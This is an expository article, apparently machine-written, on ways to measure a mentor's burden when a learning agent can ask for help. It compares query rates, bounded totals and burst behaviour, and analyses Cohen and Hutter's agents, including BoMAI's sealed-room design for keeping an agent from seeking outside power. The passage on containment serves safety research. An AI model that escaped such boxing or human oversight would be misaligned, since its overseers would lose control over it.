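# Vanishing query rate and bounded total queries as measures of a mentor's burden

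## Background: an agent that can ask a mentor, and four ways to count its questions

A learning agent that can ask for help is a program that, at each step of a task, either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor. The mentor is a person or trusted piece of software that already knows how to behave acceptably. Machine learning researchers study these agents for tasks where a wrong action can do permanent harm, such as surgery or driving. They usually prove a pair of theorems, one showing that the agent ends up doing about as well as its mentor and the other that it does not ask for too much help.

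There is no agreed definition of asking a mentor too much. Some proofs show that the fraction of steps the agent spends asking shrinks towards zero. Others bound the number of questions, either over the agent's lifetime or within one attempt at the task. The mentor's workload can differ greatly between these guarantees, even though they sound similar.

### The setting

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a protocol that most related work shares, with small changes. Time runs in steps from 1 to the horizon $T$, which is the length of the run over which the agent is judged. At step $t$ the agent sees a state, which describes its current situation, and decides whether to ask. If it asks, the mentor shows the action they would take in that state. The agent then acts, and the environment moves to a new state. Nobody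 resets the environment if things go badly.

In Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the mentor takes the action directly, so the agent gives up control for one step when it asks. Under either arrangement, a query is one step on which the agent asks the mentor.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the current state or the whole history so far. It returns either an action or a probability for each action. The mentor has a policy too, which the agent does not know at the start and learns about only from the mentor's answers.

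Regret measures how much worse the agent does than a reference policy. If the mentor would have collected 95 units of reward over a run and the agent collects 90, the agent's regret against the mentor is 5. Plaut and colleagues use the mentor as the reference, though the mentor may be far from perfect, while Kosoy uses the best possible policy.

Both regret and the number of queries normally grow with the horizon, so the theorems concern how fast they grow. A quantity grows sublinearly, written $o(T)$, if its ratio to $T$ tends to zero as $T$ increases. The square root of $T$ qualifies, since its ratio to $T$ falls from a tenth when $T$ is 100 to a thousandth when $T$ is a million. $T/50$ does not qualify, since it is always 2% of $T$. Theorists call a learner with sublinear regret "no-regret", which is a little misleading. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) defines the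 term to mean that the average regret per step must vanish, so the total can keep rising. Plaut and colleagues also require the query count to grow sublinearly, and treat an agent that meets this requirement as having become self-sufficient.

### Why trial and error is not enough

Kosoy gives a small example of what goes wrong without a mentor. An agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$. As long as it takes $a$, it earns a reward of 1 per step. If it ever takes $b$, it enters a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. Kosoy calls such a state a trap. A second environment is identical except that $a$ and $b$ swap roles. At its first step, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. If it picks $b$ with probability $p$, then over $T$ steps it loses about $pT$ units of reward on average in the first environment and about $(1-p)T$ in the second, and one of those is at least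 $T/2$. So no algorithm has sublinear regret in both. With a mentor that avoids traps, the agent would need to ask only one question. The mentor takes the safe action, and the agent copies it for the rest of the run.

Most of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming either that every mistake is recoverable or that the environment restarts at regular intervals. Some definitions of regret have a similar but less obvious effect, because they compare the agent with the best policy available from its current state. An agent already in the trap then scores perfectly, since no available policy does better.

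Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a broad class of agents cannot learn to steer clear of danger, however clever they are. The performance of these agents is sure to approach the best achievable from their position in any computable environment. Such an agent must keep trying every behaviour, because for any behaviour it has tried only a limited number of times, there is some environment, consistent with everything it has seen, in which one more try brings maximal reward forever. If one of those behaviours carries even a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent each time, the probability of surviving 5,000 tries is under 1%, and it approaches zero as the tries continue. The agent therefore eventually either gets destroyed or loses the ability to reach the states in which destruction is possible,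 which the paper counts as incapacitation. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no permanent near-maximal reward.

Cohen and colleagues respond by leaving exploration to a mentor. This helps only if the mentor can be trusted at the task, as a pilot can with flying or a surgeon with surgery. The mentor could instead watch constantly and step in when the agent is about to do something dangerous. They grant that this is better where it works, but a person who avoids a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar may not recognise it when a machine begins to carry it out. A mentor who answers questions only needs to act normally.

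### Why a performance guarantee needs a limit on asking

An agent that asks its mentor at every step does exactly what the mentor would do, so its regret against the mentor is zero, but it saves the mentor no work.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, build an agent that imitates a demonstrator, and most of their theorems concern how closely the imitation resembles the original. They point out that an imitator that always queried the demonstrator would easily satisfy those theorems, so they first prove that the probability of querying goes to zero. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, face a stronger version of this objection. They prove that their entirely impractical design learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, and they describe the result as human-level intelligence.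 But the design includes a human, so without a limit on how often the human takes over, the theorem would show only that a system containing a general intelligence can be generally intelligent.

Whether a regret bound is informative without a count of the agent's questions depends on the reference policy. If the reference is the mentor's own policy, the bound is trivial, because an agent can meet it by always deferring. Kosoy's bound is informative because it measures regret against the best policy, which the mentor may fall well short of. Kosoy's mentor only has to avoid traps and have some small chance of picking the best action at each step. In an environment with no traps, a mentor who acts at random meets these conditions. An agent that always defers to this mentor also acts at random, so its regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

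Never asking is no better, and even asking rarely can be dangerous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that makes a sublinear number of queries will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one. Their positive results require limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be.

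The same tension appears when the agent has nobody to ask and can only stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a driving policy that can pull over when it meets conditions unlike its training data, such as a blizzard. The policy could avoid crashes by never driving at all, so the paper defines a stopping rate alongside regret.

### Four measures on one run

Suppose a robot carries parcels around a hospital, and a porter acts as its mentor. At each step the robot reaches a junction and either picks a corridor or asks the porter. After five steps it returns to the depot and starts a new delivery round. Each round is an episode, which is a stretch of steps that ends in a restart. Over 20 steps, the robot asks at steps 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 14.

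| Steps | Asked at | Questions in this episode | Total so far | Query rate so far | Query probability at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6–10 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 11–15 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 16–20 | none | 0 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The lifetime total is the query count $N_T$, here 6. A guarantee on it has the form $N_T \le K$, where $K$ does not depend on the length of the run. The query rate is $N_T/T$, here 6/20 or 0.30. The corresponding guarantee is that the rate tends to zero, which is equivalent to the query count growing sublinearly in $T$. The numbers of queries per episode are 4, 1, 1 and 0, so a per-episode cap of 4 would have held throughout. That cap still permits 4 questions in every future episode, so it does not by itself guarantee a bounded total or a vanishing rate.

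The query probability $\theta_t$ is the chance that the agent asks at step $t$, given everything that has happened so far. It can't be determined from the record of questions, which shows only whether the agent asked at each step. At step 20, for example, the robot had a one-in-ten chance of asking and did not ask.

Such a probability often comes from Bayesian reasoning. The agent starts with a list of policies the mentor might be following and a weight on each, called the prior. After each answer it shifts weight towards the policies that gave that answer a higher probability, and the updated weights are called the posterior. For example, the robot might have two equally weighted candidates for the porter's policy at a junction, one turning left with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.5. If the porter turns left, the posterior weight on the first candidate rises to 0.35/0.60,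 or about 0.58.

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues built uses this uncertainty to set how often it asks. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-credible candidate assigns to it, and asks with the probability left over. In the example, left gets 0.5 and right gets 0.3, so the imitator asks with probability 0.2. As the candidates come to agree, this probability falls toward zero. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) use a different rule, in which the agent asks when the mentor might plausibly earn much more than the agent's own cautious plan would. They prove that $\theta_t$ tends to zero under this rule too.

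All four measures depend on what counts as a step. The imitation paper includes a toy simulation in which the demonstrator recommends restaurants to a travel agency's clients. Over 20 runs, the imitator averaged about 487 queries per 32,768-step run, a rate of 1.5%. But only three steps in eight require a recommendation, and the rate is about 4% if only those roughly 12,300 steps are counted. In the 2019 design, the mentor takes over for whole episodes, so a single decision to ask commits the mentor to every step of the episode.

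### Average runs and actual runs

Since the agent or its environment may behave randomly, the query count varies from run to run, and a theorem has to specify in what sense it limits the count. Many theorems limit the expected count, which is the average over all possible runs. Plaut and colleagues define sublinear querying this way, taking the worst case over environments and mentors and the average over chance events. An average can hide rare runs with far more questions. For example, an agent that asks 50 questions in 99 runs out of 100 and 5,000 in the remaining one has an expected count of 99.5, although no single run has that count.

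Other theorems hold with probability one, which means that the exceptions together have probability zero. Such a guarantee applies to the run the mentor actually gets, but it may not include a time by which it takes effect. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their result is only asymptotic, and they give no bound on how many questions the agent asks before its probability of asking becomes small.

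If the expected lifetime total of queries is finite, then the total is finite with probability one, because any positive probability of an infinite total would make the expected total infinite. The converse is false. For example, an agent's lifetime total could be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. This total is finite with probability one, but its expected value is infinite. Kosoy uses a form between these two, which bounds the probability that the number of queries exceeds any chosen number $K$. This is probably the most useful of the three for someone planning a mentor's workload.

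### From counts to costs

The literature mostly leaves open which of these measures matches the mentor's actual burden. Plaut and colleagues treat regret and queries as separate objectives. They note that the two could be merged, but that it is unclear how to set the trade-off. Setting it would require deciding how much a question burdens the mentor.

Which measure best describes the burden of the porter's six questions depends on what the hospital cares about. If it pays for each answer, the bill depends on the total. If the porter has other duties, the problem is the first round, with four questions in five junctions, and a per-episode cap would address it. If the hospital wants to know how many robots one porter can serve, the rate matters. Cohen and colleagues use this reasoning to suggest that many copies of their agent could share a single mentor, which works even though a vanishing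 rate allows the questions to continue forever. They also suggest dismissing the mentor once the agent performs well enough, which caps the total but gives up any guarantee of further improvement. None of the four measures records the burden on the porter of having to stay within reach for all 20 junctions in case a question comes.

The number of interruptions also differs from the number of questions. The robot asked its first three questions in a row, so a porter could have answered them all in one visit, and the six questions made four interruptions. Hoque and colleagues (2021), whose work Cohen and colleagues describe, designed an imitation learner around this observation. Once it starts asking, it keeps asking until its estimated error falls below a second, lower threshold. It asks more questions in total than the method it was adapted from, but interrupts its supervisor less often.

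## What a vanishing rate implies about the total

An agent that never asks more than 500 questions has a query rate of at most 1% after 50,000 steps and at most 0.01% after five million. The same division works for any cap, so a bounded total implies a vanishing rate. The converse fails, because the rate can vanish while the total grows without limit. The number of questions over a long run depends on how fast the rate falls, which a guarantee that $N_T/T$ tends to zero does not specify.

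### How many questions a small rate can hide

The table lists three query counts that grow without limit even though the rate vanishes. Each count's rate is in brackets, and $\ln T$ is the natural logarithm of $T$.

| Query count | $T$ = 10,000 | $T$ = 1,000,000 | $T$ = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln T$ | 9 (1 in 1,086) | 14 (1 in 72,382) | 21 (1 in 48 million) |
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 100 (1 in 100) | 1,000 (1 in 1,000) | 31,623 (1 in 31,623) |
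| $T^{2/3}$ | 464 (1 in 22) | 10,000 (1 in 100) | 1,000,000 (1 in 1,000) |

Sublinear query counts can place very different burdens on a mentor. Suppose the agent takes one step per second, so that a billion steps last about 32 years. With a count of $T^{2/3}$, the mentor answers about 1,950 questions on the first day and still gets about 58 a day at the end. With $\sqrt{T}$, the mentor answers 294 questions on the first day and one or two a day at the end. With $\ln T$, the mentor answers 11 questions on the first day and nine or ten more over the rest of the 32 years.

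The decline can also be much slower. A count of $T/\ln T$ is sublinear because its rate, $1/\ln T$, goes to zero, but after a billion steps it amounts to 48 million questions, or 4.8% of all steps. The rate falls to half that only after a billion billion steps. So an $o(T)$ guarantee that doesn't specify how fast the rate falls implies almost nothing about the count at any particular horizon.

A bounded total isn't necessarily a light burden either. A cap of ten million questions is formally a stronger guarantee than a count that grows like $\sqrt{T}$. But an agent whose count grows like $\sqrt{T}$ needs $10^{14}$ steps to ask ten million questions, which takes about three million years at one step per second. Over any run that a human mentor could live through, the $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee is more reassuring.

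### When the questions stop

The expected number of questions over $T$ steps equals the sum of the probabilities of asking at each step, even when the steps influence each other. Sigman (2009), in *Borel-Cantelli Lemmas*, uses this identity to prove the first Borel-Cantelli lemma. The lemma implies that if these probabilities, all calculated before the run begins, have a finite sum over all steps, then the number of questions is finite with probability one. If the steps are independent, an infinite sum implies infinitely many questions with probability one.

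A learning agent's queries are not independent, because each answer changes how uncertain the agent is later. Without independence, the converse can fail, and Durham University's *Sequences of events and their limits* gives a counterexample. In terms of queries, an agent draws a number $X$ uniformly between 0 and 1 before it starts, then asks at step $t$ whenever $X$ is below $1/t$. If $X$ is 0.03, it asks at steps 1 to 33 and never again. Before $X$ is drawn, the chance of a question at step $t$ is $1/t$. These chances have an infinite sum, but every run contains only finitely many questions.

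The remedy is to use $\theta_t$, the probability of a query at step $t$ given the history so far. In this example, $\theta_t$ is $(t-1)/t$ as long as the agent has asked at every previous step. After the first silent step, $X$ is known to be too large for any further queries, so $\theta_t$ is zero from then on. The sum of the $\theta_t$ is therefore finite on every run, as is the number of queries.

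That agreement is general. The conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma, due to the mathematician Paul Lévy, states that with probability one

$$N_\infty < \infty \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\theta_t < \infty,$$

where $N_\infty$ is the lifetime total. It needs no assumption about how the agent chooses when to ask, or about how the environment or the mentor behaves. Ying and Degenne (2022), in *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib*, checked a proof of it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

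Their proof works with the difference between the count and the running sum of the query probabilities,

$$D_T = N_T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t.$$

If $\theta_t$ is 0.2 at some step, $D$ rises by 0.8 with probability 0.2 and falls by 0.2 with probability 0.8, so its average change is zero. The same holds for any other value of $\theta_t$. This makes $D$ a martingale, the mathematical version of a fair game. By a standard result, if no single round of a fair game can change the player's winnings by more than a fixed amount, then on any run where the winnings stay below some ceiling, they settle at a finite limit (again with probability one).

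Suppose the agent asks 40 questions in total on some run. Then $D$ never exceeds 40, so it settles. The count has settled too, so the sum of the query probabilities must be finite. Conversely, suppose the query probabilities add up to 40. Then $-D$, which is also a fair game, never exceeds 40, so $D$ settles and the count must be finite.

The lemma applies to each run separately. If an agent's later query probabilities depend on what it has seen, it may stop asking questions on some runs and keep asking forever on others.

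### Asking with probability 1/t or 1/t²

An agent could ask a question at each step $t$ with probability $\theta_t = 1/t$, independently of the other steps. The probabilities tend to zero but have an infinite sum, so the questions never end. The expected number of questions in the first $T$ steps is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/T$, which is about $\ln T + 0.58$, or roughly 14 after a million steps and 21 after a billion.

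The chance that the agent asks nothing after step $T$ up to and including step $2T$ is

$$\frac{T}{T+1}\cdot\frac{T+1}{T+2}\cdots\frac{2T-1}{2T} = \frac{1}{2},$$

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. This is true at every age. After a year of running, there is an even chance that the whole second year passes without a question, and a one-in-ten chance that nothing comes for nine years. The mentor still knows that another question will come. The average wait for it is infinite, since the chance of waiting until step $sT$ falls only as $1/s$.

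This agent and the one with the secret number have the same expected count at every horizon, yet one asks forever and the other stops on every run, often quite early. A bound on only the expected count at each horizon therefore can't establish whether the questions end, unless the bound stays finite as the horizon grows.

Now let $\theta_t = 1/t^2$. The sum is $\pi^2/6$, so the total number of questions is finite with probability one and averages about 1.64. The agent certainly asks at step 1. By the same kind of cancellation, the chance that it never asks again after step $T$ is exactly $T/(T+1)$. The first question is therefore the only one with probability 1/2, and the chance of any question after step 100 is below 1%.

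A finite total need not be bounded. The $1/t^2$ agent asks at all of the first five steps with probability 1 in 14,400. For any $K$, it has a positive probability of asking at all of the first $K$ steps, so no number caps the total on every run. Large totals are very unlikely, though. *Moment estimates*, among other sources, records the relevant theorem, by David Freedman.

*Moment estimates in the first Borel-Cantelli Lemma with applications to mean deviation* (2022) restates the result that when the events are independent and their probabilities have a finite sum, the average of $e^{rN_\infty}$ is finite for every number $r$. The chance of a total above $K$ therefore shrinks faster than any exponential in $K$. For the $1/t^2$ agent, a standard bound of this type puts the chance of ten or more questions below 1 in 10,000.

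The border between stopping and continuing is too fine to detect in practice. Durham University's notes include the family $1/(t(\ln t)^\beta)$, which has a finite sum only if $\beta$ is greater than 1. Starting from step 3, an agent that asks at this rate with $\beta = 1$ asks about 3.1 questions on average in its first billion steps, and one with $\beta = 2$ asks about 1.0. The first will go on asking forever and the second will stop, but no mentor could tell this from the record or would have much reason to care. Whether the total is finite depends on the infinite future, so over a fixed horizon it can matter much less than the number of questions asked.

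### From sums of powers to growth rates

Some guarantees bound the sum of a power of the query probabilities. The expected sum is finite for the squared probabilities, taken over episodes, in the 2019 design by Cohen and colleagues, and for the cubed probabilities in the later imitator by Cohen and colleagues. Squaring or cubing makes small probabilities much smaller, so such a sum can be finite even when the probabilities themselves add up to infinity.

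Hölder's inequality converts these guarantees into limits on the count. It states that for non-negative numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$, and for $p$ and $q$ greater than 1 with $1/p + 1/q = 1$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t b_t \le \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t^p\Big)^{1/p}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

Set $a_t = \theta_t$ and $b_t = 1$. The last factor becomes $T^{1/q}$, which is $T^{1-1/p}$. If the $p$-th powers of the query probabilities have an expected sum of at most $C$, averaging over runs gives

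$$\mathbb{E}[N_T] \le C^{1/p}\,T^{1-1/p}.$$

The bound still holds after averaging because the mean of a $p$-th root is never more than the $p$-th root of the mean. The bound is $\sqrt{CT}$ for squares and $C^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for cubes. Cohen and colleagues derive the cubic case in an appendix with an equivalent argument, that the cube of an average is at most the average of the cubes.

The constant matters as much as the exponent over a realistic run. With $C = 1{,}000$ and a million steps, the bound is about 31,600 questions for squares and 100,000 for cubes. Until $T$ exceeds $C$, the bound is no better than the trivial limit of one question per step.

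No smaller bound follows from the same assumption. If an agent asks with a constant probability of 0.001 for a million steps and then stops, its squared query probabilities sum to 1, and its expected number of queries is 1,000, exactly the square root of a million. That total is finite, but a finite sum of squares also allows an infinite total. If $\theta_t = t^{-0.6}$, the squares sum to about 5.6, but the probabilities sum to infinity, so the questions never end. This agent asks about 626 times on average in the first million steps and nearly 10,000 times in the first billion.

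The $1/t^2$ agent also has a finite sum of squares, and it soon stops querying. A bound on the sum of squares or cubes therefore limits how fast the number of queries can grow, but does not determine whether it stops growing. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound allows infinite querying.

### Bursts

An average over the whole run can also fail to show when the questions arrive. For example, suppose an agent asks $k$ questions in a row starting at step $2^k$, for each positive integer $k$. It asks at step 2, at steps 4 and 5, at steps 8, 9 and 10, and so on. By step 1,000,000 it has asked 190 questions, and by step 1,000,000,000 it has asked 435, or about one question per 2.3 million steps. But the latest burst contained 29 questions, and the next will contain 30.

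During each burst the query probability is 1, so $\theta_t$ does not tend to zero even though the query rate does. If $\theta_t$ does tend to zero, however, so does its running average and, with probability one, the query rate. A finite sum of the squares or cubes of $\theta_t$ rules out this agent, because the terms of a convergent series must tend to zero.

Cohen and colleagues write that their bound on the sum of squared exploration probabilities "essentially" makes the exploration probability fall faster than $1/\sqrt{i}$, where $i$ is the episode number. The qualifier is necessary because the bound allows isolated spikes. Suppose an agent asks with probability $1/k$ in episode $4^k$, for each positive integer $k$, and never asks in other episodes. The squares of these probabilities sum to about 1.64, but in episode 1,048,576 the agent asks with probability 0.1, about a hundred times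 $1/\sqrt{i}$.

Bursts can be much longer than 30 questions without changing how the count grows. Let an agent ask $2^k$ questions in a row starting at step $4^k$. After a billion steps it has asked 32,766 questions, close to the 31,623 in the table for $\sqrt{T}$. At one step per second, an agent that spaced out its questions to follow $\sqrt{T}$ would need its mentor once or twice a day by then. The bursty agent is silent for more than six years before its latest burst of 16,384 questions, which takes four and a half hours if the mentor can answer one per second. A person who needs ten seconds per answer would be busy for about 45 hours.

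Under a vanishing query rate, bursts of questions can still be enormous, as long as their length becomes a vanishing fraction of the time since the run began. A cap on the total limits every burst to the size of the cap, but the agent can still use all of its questions in one burst. Deciding how many mentors to have on duty would require a limit on the number of questions within a short window, which neither guarantee provides.

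### Why the last question looks like any other

Suppose a theorem guarantees that the total is finite with probability one. Every run then has a last question, after which the mentor could leave without missing anything. But the mentor generally can't recognise the last question when it arrives, because whether it is the last depends on what the agent does afterwards. In probability theory, a moment that someone can identify from the record so far, such as the 500th question, is called a *stopping time*. The last question generally isn't one.

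Hilary Putnam studied the same difficulty in computation in *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski* (1965). He considered machines that answer yes or no and may change their answer any finite number of times. Someone who always trusts the latest answer makes finitely many mistakes and ends up right, but "we are never sure" that the latest answer is the final one. If we knew the machine could change its answer at most three times, we could be sure after the third change, but there is no such point if we know only that the number of changes is finite.

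For the $1/t^2$ agent, the mentor can at least calculate the risk of leaving. The chance that the agent asks another question after step 1,000 is 1 in 1,001. This calculation requires knowing the later query probabilities, or a bound on their sum from that step onwards. A theorem that proves only that the total is finite provides neither. A bound on the expected total is not enough either, because it limits the number of questions but not their timing. An agent that asks only two questions might ask one at the first step and the other at the billionth.

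To leave with certainty, a mentor must know that every later query probability is zero. The agent with the secret number meets this condition at its first step without a query, provided that the mentor knows the rule it follows. If an agent's future behaviour is less transparent, a known cap on its total queries is enough once the agent has reached it. Under a cap of 500, the mentor can leave after answering the 500th question. But if the agent has asked only 37 questions, up to 463 more may come, with no deadline, so the mentor may have to wait for the rest of the run even if the agent never asks another.

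## Proofs for Bayesian agents whose probability of asking fades

Between 2019 and 2021, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and several co-authors published four Bayesian agents whose query probability shrinks as they learn. All four keep a weighted list of candidate policies for the mentor. Three also keep a list of candidate models of the environment, which the fourth doesn't need because it only imitates the mentor.

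The proofs assume very little about the environment, which may depend on everything that has happened so far and may contain traps. They do assume that the agent's lists of candidates include the true mentor policy and, if the agent also models the environment, the true environment. This is plausible only if the lists are enormous, such as a list of all computable policies, and no computer could run the agents in that form. The theorems are therefore about what is possible in principle, although two of the agents were also tried on small problems.

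### Asking in proportion to what there is to learn

BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, is the 2019 design in which the mentor takes over for whole episodes. Before episode $i$, the agent calculates how much it expects to learn from watching the mentor, a quantity called the expected information gain, $\text{IG}_i$. It then hands the episode over with probability

$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \eta\,\text{IG}_i\},$$

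where $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designers choose.

Information gain measures how far the weights on the candidates move. It is the logarithm of new weight over old weight, averaged using the new weights. In the hospital example, two equally weighted candidates had the porter turning left with probability 0.7 or 0.5. One answer has an expected gain of about 0.021, so with $\eta = 10$ the agent would ask with probability 0.21. The expected gain from all future answers together is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which is the gain from moving from even odds to certainty.

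The probability of asking fades because this supply is finite. In episode $i$ the agent explores with probability $p_i$ and then gains $\text{IG}_i$ on average, so its expected gain is at least $p_i\,\text{IG}_i$. Because $\text{IG}_i$ is at least $p_i/\eta$, the expected gain is at least $p_i^2/\eta$. The sum of the expected gains over all episodes cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, $\text{Ent}(w)$, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty.

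That argument uses the agent's own expectations, which average over all the candidates. The true environment $\mu$ and the true mentor policy $\pi^h$ may have only a small share of that average. Correcting for this, Cohen and colleagues obtain

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i} p_i^2 \;\le\; C = \frac{\eta\,\text{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}.$$

By Hölder's inequality, the mentor takes over at most $\sqrt{Cn}$ of the first $n$ episodes in expectation. If each episode has $m$ steps, the mentor works for at most $m\sqrt{Cn}$ steps in expectation.

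The constant can be very large. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 environments and 1,000 mentor policies, all equally likely, and $\eta = 1$. The entropy is only 13.8, but the correction multiplies it by a million, so $C$ is 13.8 million. The bound exceeds the number of episodes until episode 13.8 million, and after a billion episodes it still allows the mentor to take control in 12% of them.

Designers could shrink $C$ by choosing a smaller $\eta$. With $\eta$ at one millionth, the bound in the same example falls to about 3,700 of the first million episodes. BoMAI's performance theorem still guarantees that the agent eventually does about as well as the mentor. But an agent that asks so rarely learns slowly, and no theorem limits how long it might perform badly before then. A low bound on questions is therefore not enough reason to choose a particular $\eta$.

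Strengthening BoMAI's main safety guarantee also loosens its bound on questions. The agent works in a sealed room and cares only about reward within the current episode, so it should have no reason to seek power outside. To make the agent likely to come to believe this, its prior penalises world-models that need a lot of memory during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's prior weight by a factor below 1, and the safety guarantee becomes more certain as this factor approaches zero. If the true model needs 100 cells, halving the factor divides that model's prior weight by about $10^{30}$ and multiplies $C$ by about as much.

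The paper's description of $p_i$ as "essentially" $o(1/\sqrt{i})$ doesn't strictly follow, because $p_i$ can spike in isolated episodes, but two weaker statements do. The fraction of episodes in which $p_i$ exceeds any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt{i}$ tends to zero, and so does the expected number of mentor-led episodes in the first $n$, divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The description is therefore accurate for a mentor who cares about the long-run average, but not for one who needs to know that there will be few queries next week.

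These results leave out BoMAI's operator, a second person who sits in the sealed room, reads the agent's output, and types in observations and rewards. Cohen and colleagues note that an automatic reward-giver could replace the operator on simple tasks. On harder ones, such as judging a research proposal, the operator attends every episode, so total human time still grows in proportion to the number of episodes even though the mentor's share of them tends to zero.

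### Bursts of every length

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose as an alternative to reckless exploration, applies the same idea without episodes. This makes the rule more complicated, because the agent needs several mentor-led steps in a row to learn some things. If the mentor needs five steps to reach an unfamiliar room, an agent that asks for one step at a time may never see what is inside.

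Mentee therefore considers bursts of every length $m$. Write $G_m(s)$ for the expected information gain from $m$ mentor-led steps starting at step $s$. The query probability is

$$\theta_t=\sum_{m\ge1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,G_m(t-k)\Big\},$$

leaving out any terms from before the run began. The weights for bursts of length $m$ add up to $1/(m(m+1))$, and the weights for all lengths add up to 1. The inner sum looks back over the last $m-1$ steps. If a five-step burst looked valuable at step 100, it keeps the query probability up at steps 101 to 104, so the agent has some chance of completing the burst.

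The theorem is much weaker than BoMAI's. It shows only that $\theta_t$ tends to zero with probability one and gives no rate, so a mentor cannot use it to work out how many questions to expect by a given date.

A lemma in the proof bounds how fast the number of questions from bursts of each length can grow. For a burst of length $m$, the agent collects the information only if it asks $m$ times in a row. The finite supply of information therefore limits the sum of the $(m+1)$-th powers of that burst's contribution to $\theta_t$. By Hölder's inequality, bursts of length $m$ contribute at most on the order of $T^{m/(m+1)}$ questions. This bound is $\sqrt{T}$ for single steps, $T^{2/3}$ for two-step bursts and $T^{9/10}$ for nine-step bursts, and its exponent approaches 1 as $m$ increases.

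Adding up all the lengths gives a bound on Mentee's expected query rate. With $C$ defined as for BoMAI, bursts of length $m$ account for at most a fraction

$$m\left(\frac{C}{m^2(m+1)\,T}\right)^{1/(m+1)}$$

of the steps, and never more than $1/(m(m+1))$. After $10^{12}\times C$ steps, bursts of up to five steps account for at most 3% of steps. For longer bursts the second limit is better, and it adds up to 16.7%. The total bound is therefore still about 20% of all steps. In general it shrinks like $\ln\ln T/\ln T$, which is even slower than the $1/\ln T$ rate that allowed 48 million questions in a billion steps.

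Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. They set $\eta$ so that the agent always explored when it could gain at least 10 bits of information. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points) across 20 runs. It collected more reward than its mentor and than three agents that explored without a mentor.

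The theory could not have predicted that figure, because Mentee's prior gave equal weight to $15^{100}$ possible mentor policies, which puts $C$ above $10^{117}$. The simulation is better evidence than the theorem about the burden on this mentor, but it covers only one small grid, and Cohen and colleagues report that the deferral probability decayed slowly.

### Asking when caution looks expensive

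The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter asks its mentor for a different reason. It ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps the most likely ones until they cover a fixed share $\beta$ of the total, say 95%. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and it chooses the plan for which this lowest reward is highest. The worst-case value of the chosen plan is $Y_t$.

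Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it needs a reason to consult the mentor. At each step it samples one world-model and one mentor policy according to their posterior weights, and calculates the value $X_t$ of following that policy in that world. It also draws a positive random number $Z_t$. It asks the mentor when $X_t > Y_t + Z_t$ or when $Y_t = 0$.

Suppose the cautious plan is worth 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Half the time, the agent draws a pair in which the mentor would earn 0.7, and otherwise it draws one in which the mentor would earn 0.4. If $Z_t$ is uniform between 0 and 2, as in the paper's example, the mentor's advantage of 0.3 in the first case exceeds $Z_t$ with probability 0.15. The agent therefore asks with probability 0.075. Under this choice of $Z_t$, the query probability stays below one half whenever $Y_t$ is positive, however much the mentor would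 earn.

$Y_t$ is zero when, for every plan, some credible model predicts no reward at all. The agent then asks with certainty, and the safety theorem relies on this rule. For a broad class of events that have never happened, including disasters nobody has thought to describe, the agent's lists contain a model in which the event ends all reward forever. A sufficiently pessimistic agent treats that model as credible, so it chooses another plan or leaves the step to the mentor.

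Raising $\beta$ makes the agent more pessimistic by adding models to the credible set. At any given point in a run, this can only lower $Y_t$ and raise the chance of asking. The theorem's bound on the probability that the agent ever causes an unprecedented event is proportional to $1-\beta$, so raising $\beta$ from 99% to 99.9% cuts the bound by a factor of ten. There is no matching formula for the number of extra questions.

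Cohen and Hutter prove that the query probability $\theta_t$ tends to zero, but not how fast. They also prove that there are only finitely many forced questions, those at $Y_t = 0$, but don't give a number. The proof that $\theta_t$ tends to zero is by contradiction. If $\theta_t$ kept returning above some positive level, the sampled pairs would keep predicting more reward than the agent gets, which the performance theorem rules out in the long run. The argument doesn't show how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, apart from bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own behaviour.

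### Asking when the candidates disagree

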